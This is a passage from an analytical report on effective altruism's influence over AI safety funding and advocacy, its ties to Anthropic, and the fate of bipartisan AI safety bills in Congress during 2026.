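The chain does show that people with ties to effective altruism helped organize an important public event. Readers of the letter could learn the two nonprofits' names but would have had to look up those ties themselves.

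### Do shared assumptions narrow the agenda?

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how people in AI safety produce and spread knowledge through web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research and prize competitions. They argue that overlapping communities interested in effective altruism and existential risk have merged into one, and that its community-building and research reinforce each other. A newcomer might get career advice, research ideas and funding from people who already agree that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

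The study supports the charge of insularity against researchers. It is weaker evidence about advocates, since a former House aide or a Tea Party organizer learned politics outside those forums.

AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) links the belief that superintelligence could dwarf every other problem to funding decisions, including Open Philanthropy's $336 million for AI safety research and OpenAI's grants for work on superhuman systems. Money spent on those subjects isn't available for research on discrimination or surveillance, although these donors might not have funded that research anyway.

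In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) objects that people in mainstream debate now treat contested beliefs as settled, such as the idea that AI is the most transformative technology ever. But this belief is much more widespread than effective altruism. Maréchal's opening example is SpaceX's pitch to investors, and the Defense Department's promise to be "AI DOMINANT" makes little sense unless AI is extremely important.

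Advocacy groups that share the assumption still ask for very different things. PauseAI US wants a treaty, while ARI works on children's safety. Humans First wants visa restrictions, which an effective altruist who favors open borders would oppose.

There is better evidence that funders' assumptions narrow the agenda. Green-Lowe argued that funders preferred research because few of their staff had worked in political advocacy. Encode moved away from algorithmic bias as it came to rely on donors worried about catastrophic risk, although its founder seems to have changed her mind first. Groups with other priorities can still lobby, but they have to find other donors.

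### Too close to the companies?

Other critics say effective altruism is too weak an opponent of AI companies. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to the companies and too open to handing the future to AI, and that humanists should lead instead.

The essay appeared in AI Frontiers, which has also published a related attack by Dan Hendrycks, the executive director of CAIS, on utilitarians at AI companies. CAIS has criticized both Anthropic and effective altruism's influence, although it used to receive funding from Open Philanthropy. Williams's argument is therefore partly a dispute within AI safety, and Hendrycks's connection to the outlet is relevant to assessing it.

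The ties to Anthropic are real. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, an older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried were all early investors. When the post appeared, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism sat on a trust that could in theory exercise significant control over the company.

Elmore had condemned Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith wrote that he planned to arrange his finances so that he could afford to quit or to see Anthropic's shares fall, but he acknowledged "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives." One reader asked why he would take shares at all when his job included evaluating the character that Anthropic gives its models.

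Anthropic's leaders deny belonging to the effective altruism movement. Daniela Amodei has said "I don't identify with that terminology," and Dario Amodei has insisted he isn't a member, according to Curi and Caputo. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined the company early, called effective altruism "not a theme of the organization." According to the forum post, however, Askell was the 67th person to sign the movement's best-known giving pledge, and many early and senior employees were effective altruists. Askell may be right about the company's culture, but the denials leave out much of its history.

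The administration thinks effective altruists want to hobble AI companies, while Williams thinks they are too compromised to restrain them. Anthropic's gift to Public First Action could support either view. It helps a group that wants more regulation, but the company may hope for rules it can easily accept. The size of the gift doesn't show which view is right. A bill that Anthropic opposed and that groups with Anthropic money supported would be better evidence.

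### What happened to AI bills

The public did not turn against AI safety after the attacks. Forlini writes that hostility to AI seems to have grown, and cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. A single poll can't show a change, and the Hugging Face incident and Coxon's resignation had given people other reasons to worry. But the poll offers little evidence that the administration's campaign was working.

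Members of both parties were already writing bills on catastrophic risk when the campaign began. In July, Lieu proposed a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI model in some emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). On September 10, Gold reported that senators from both parties might introduce another bill the following week (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026).

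Senators were still working on legislation after Trump called the danger a hoax. On September 15, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). The same day, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described talks about a "duty of care," under which the commerce secretary could ask AI developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

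By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bipartisan bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The attacks may have made some Republicans more cautious, but the short time left before the election could also explain the delay. Two weeks earlier, Everett and Gold (2026) had written in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the midterms was almost gone.

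No sponsor is known to have dropped a bill because of its supporters' links to effective altruism. The campaign could still have discouraged senators from sponsoring one in the first place, which nobody outside the negotiations would see.

In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released her own principles for AI regulation. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that they include a federal role in testing. The bipartisan Senate bill on the Defense Department's AI contractors came out the same month, weeks after the department's posts against effective altruism.
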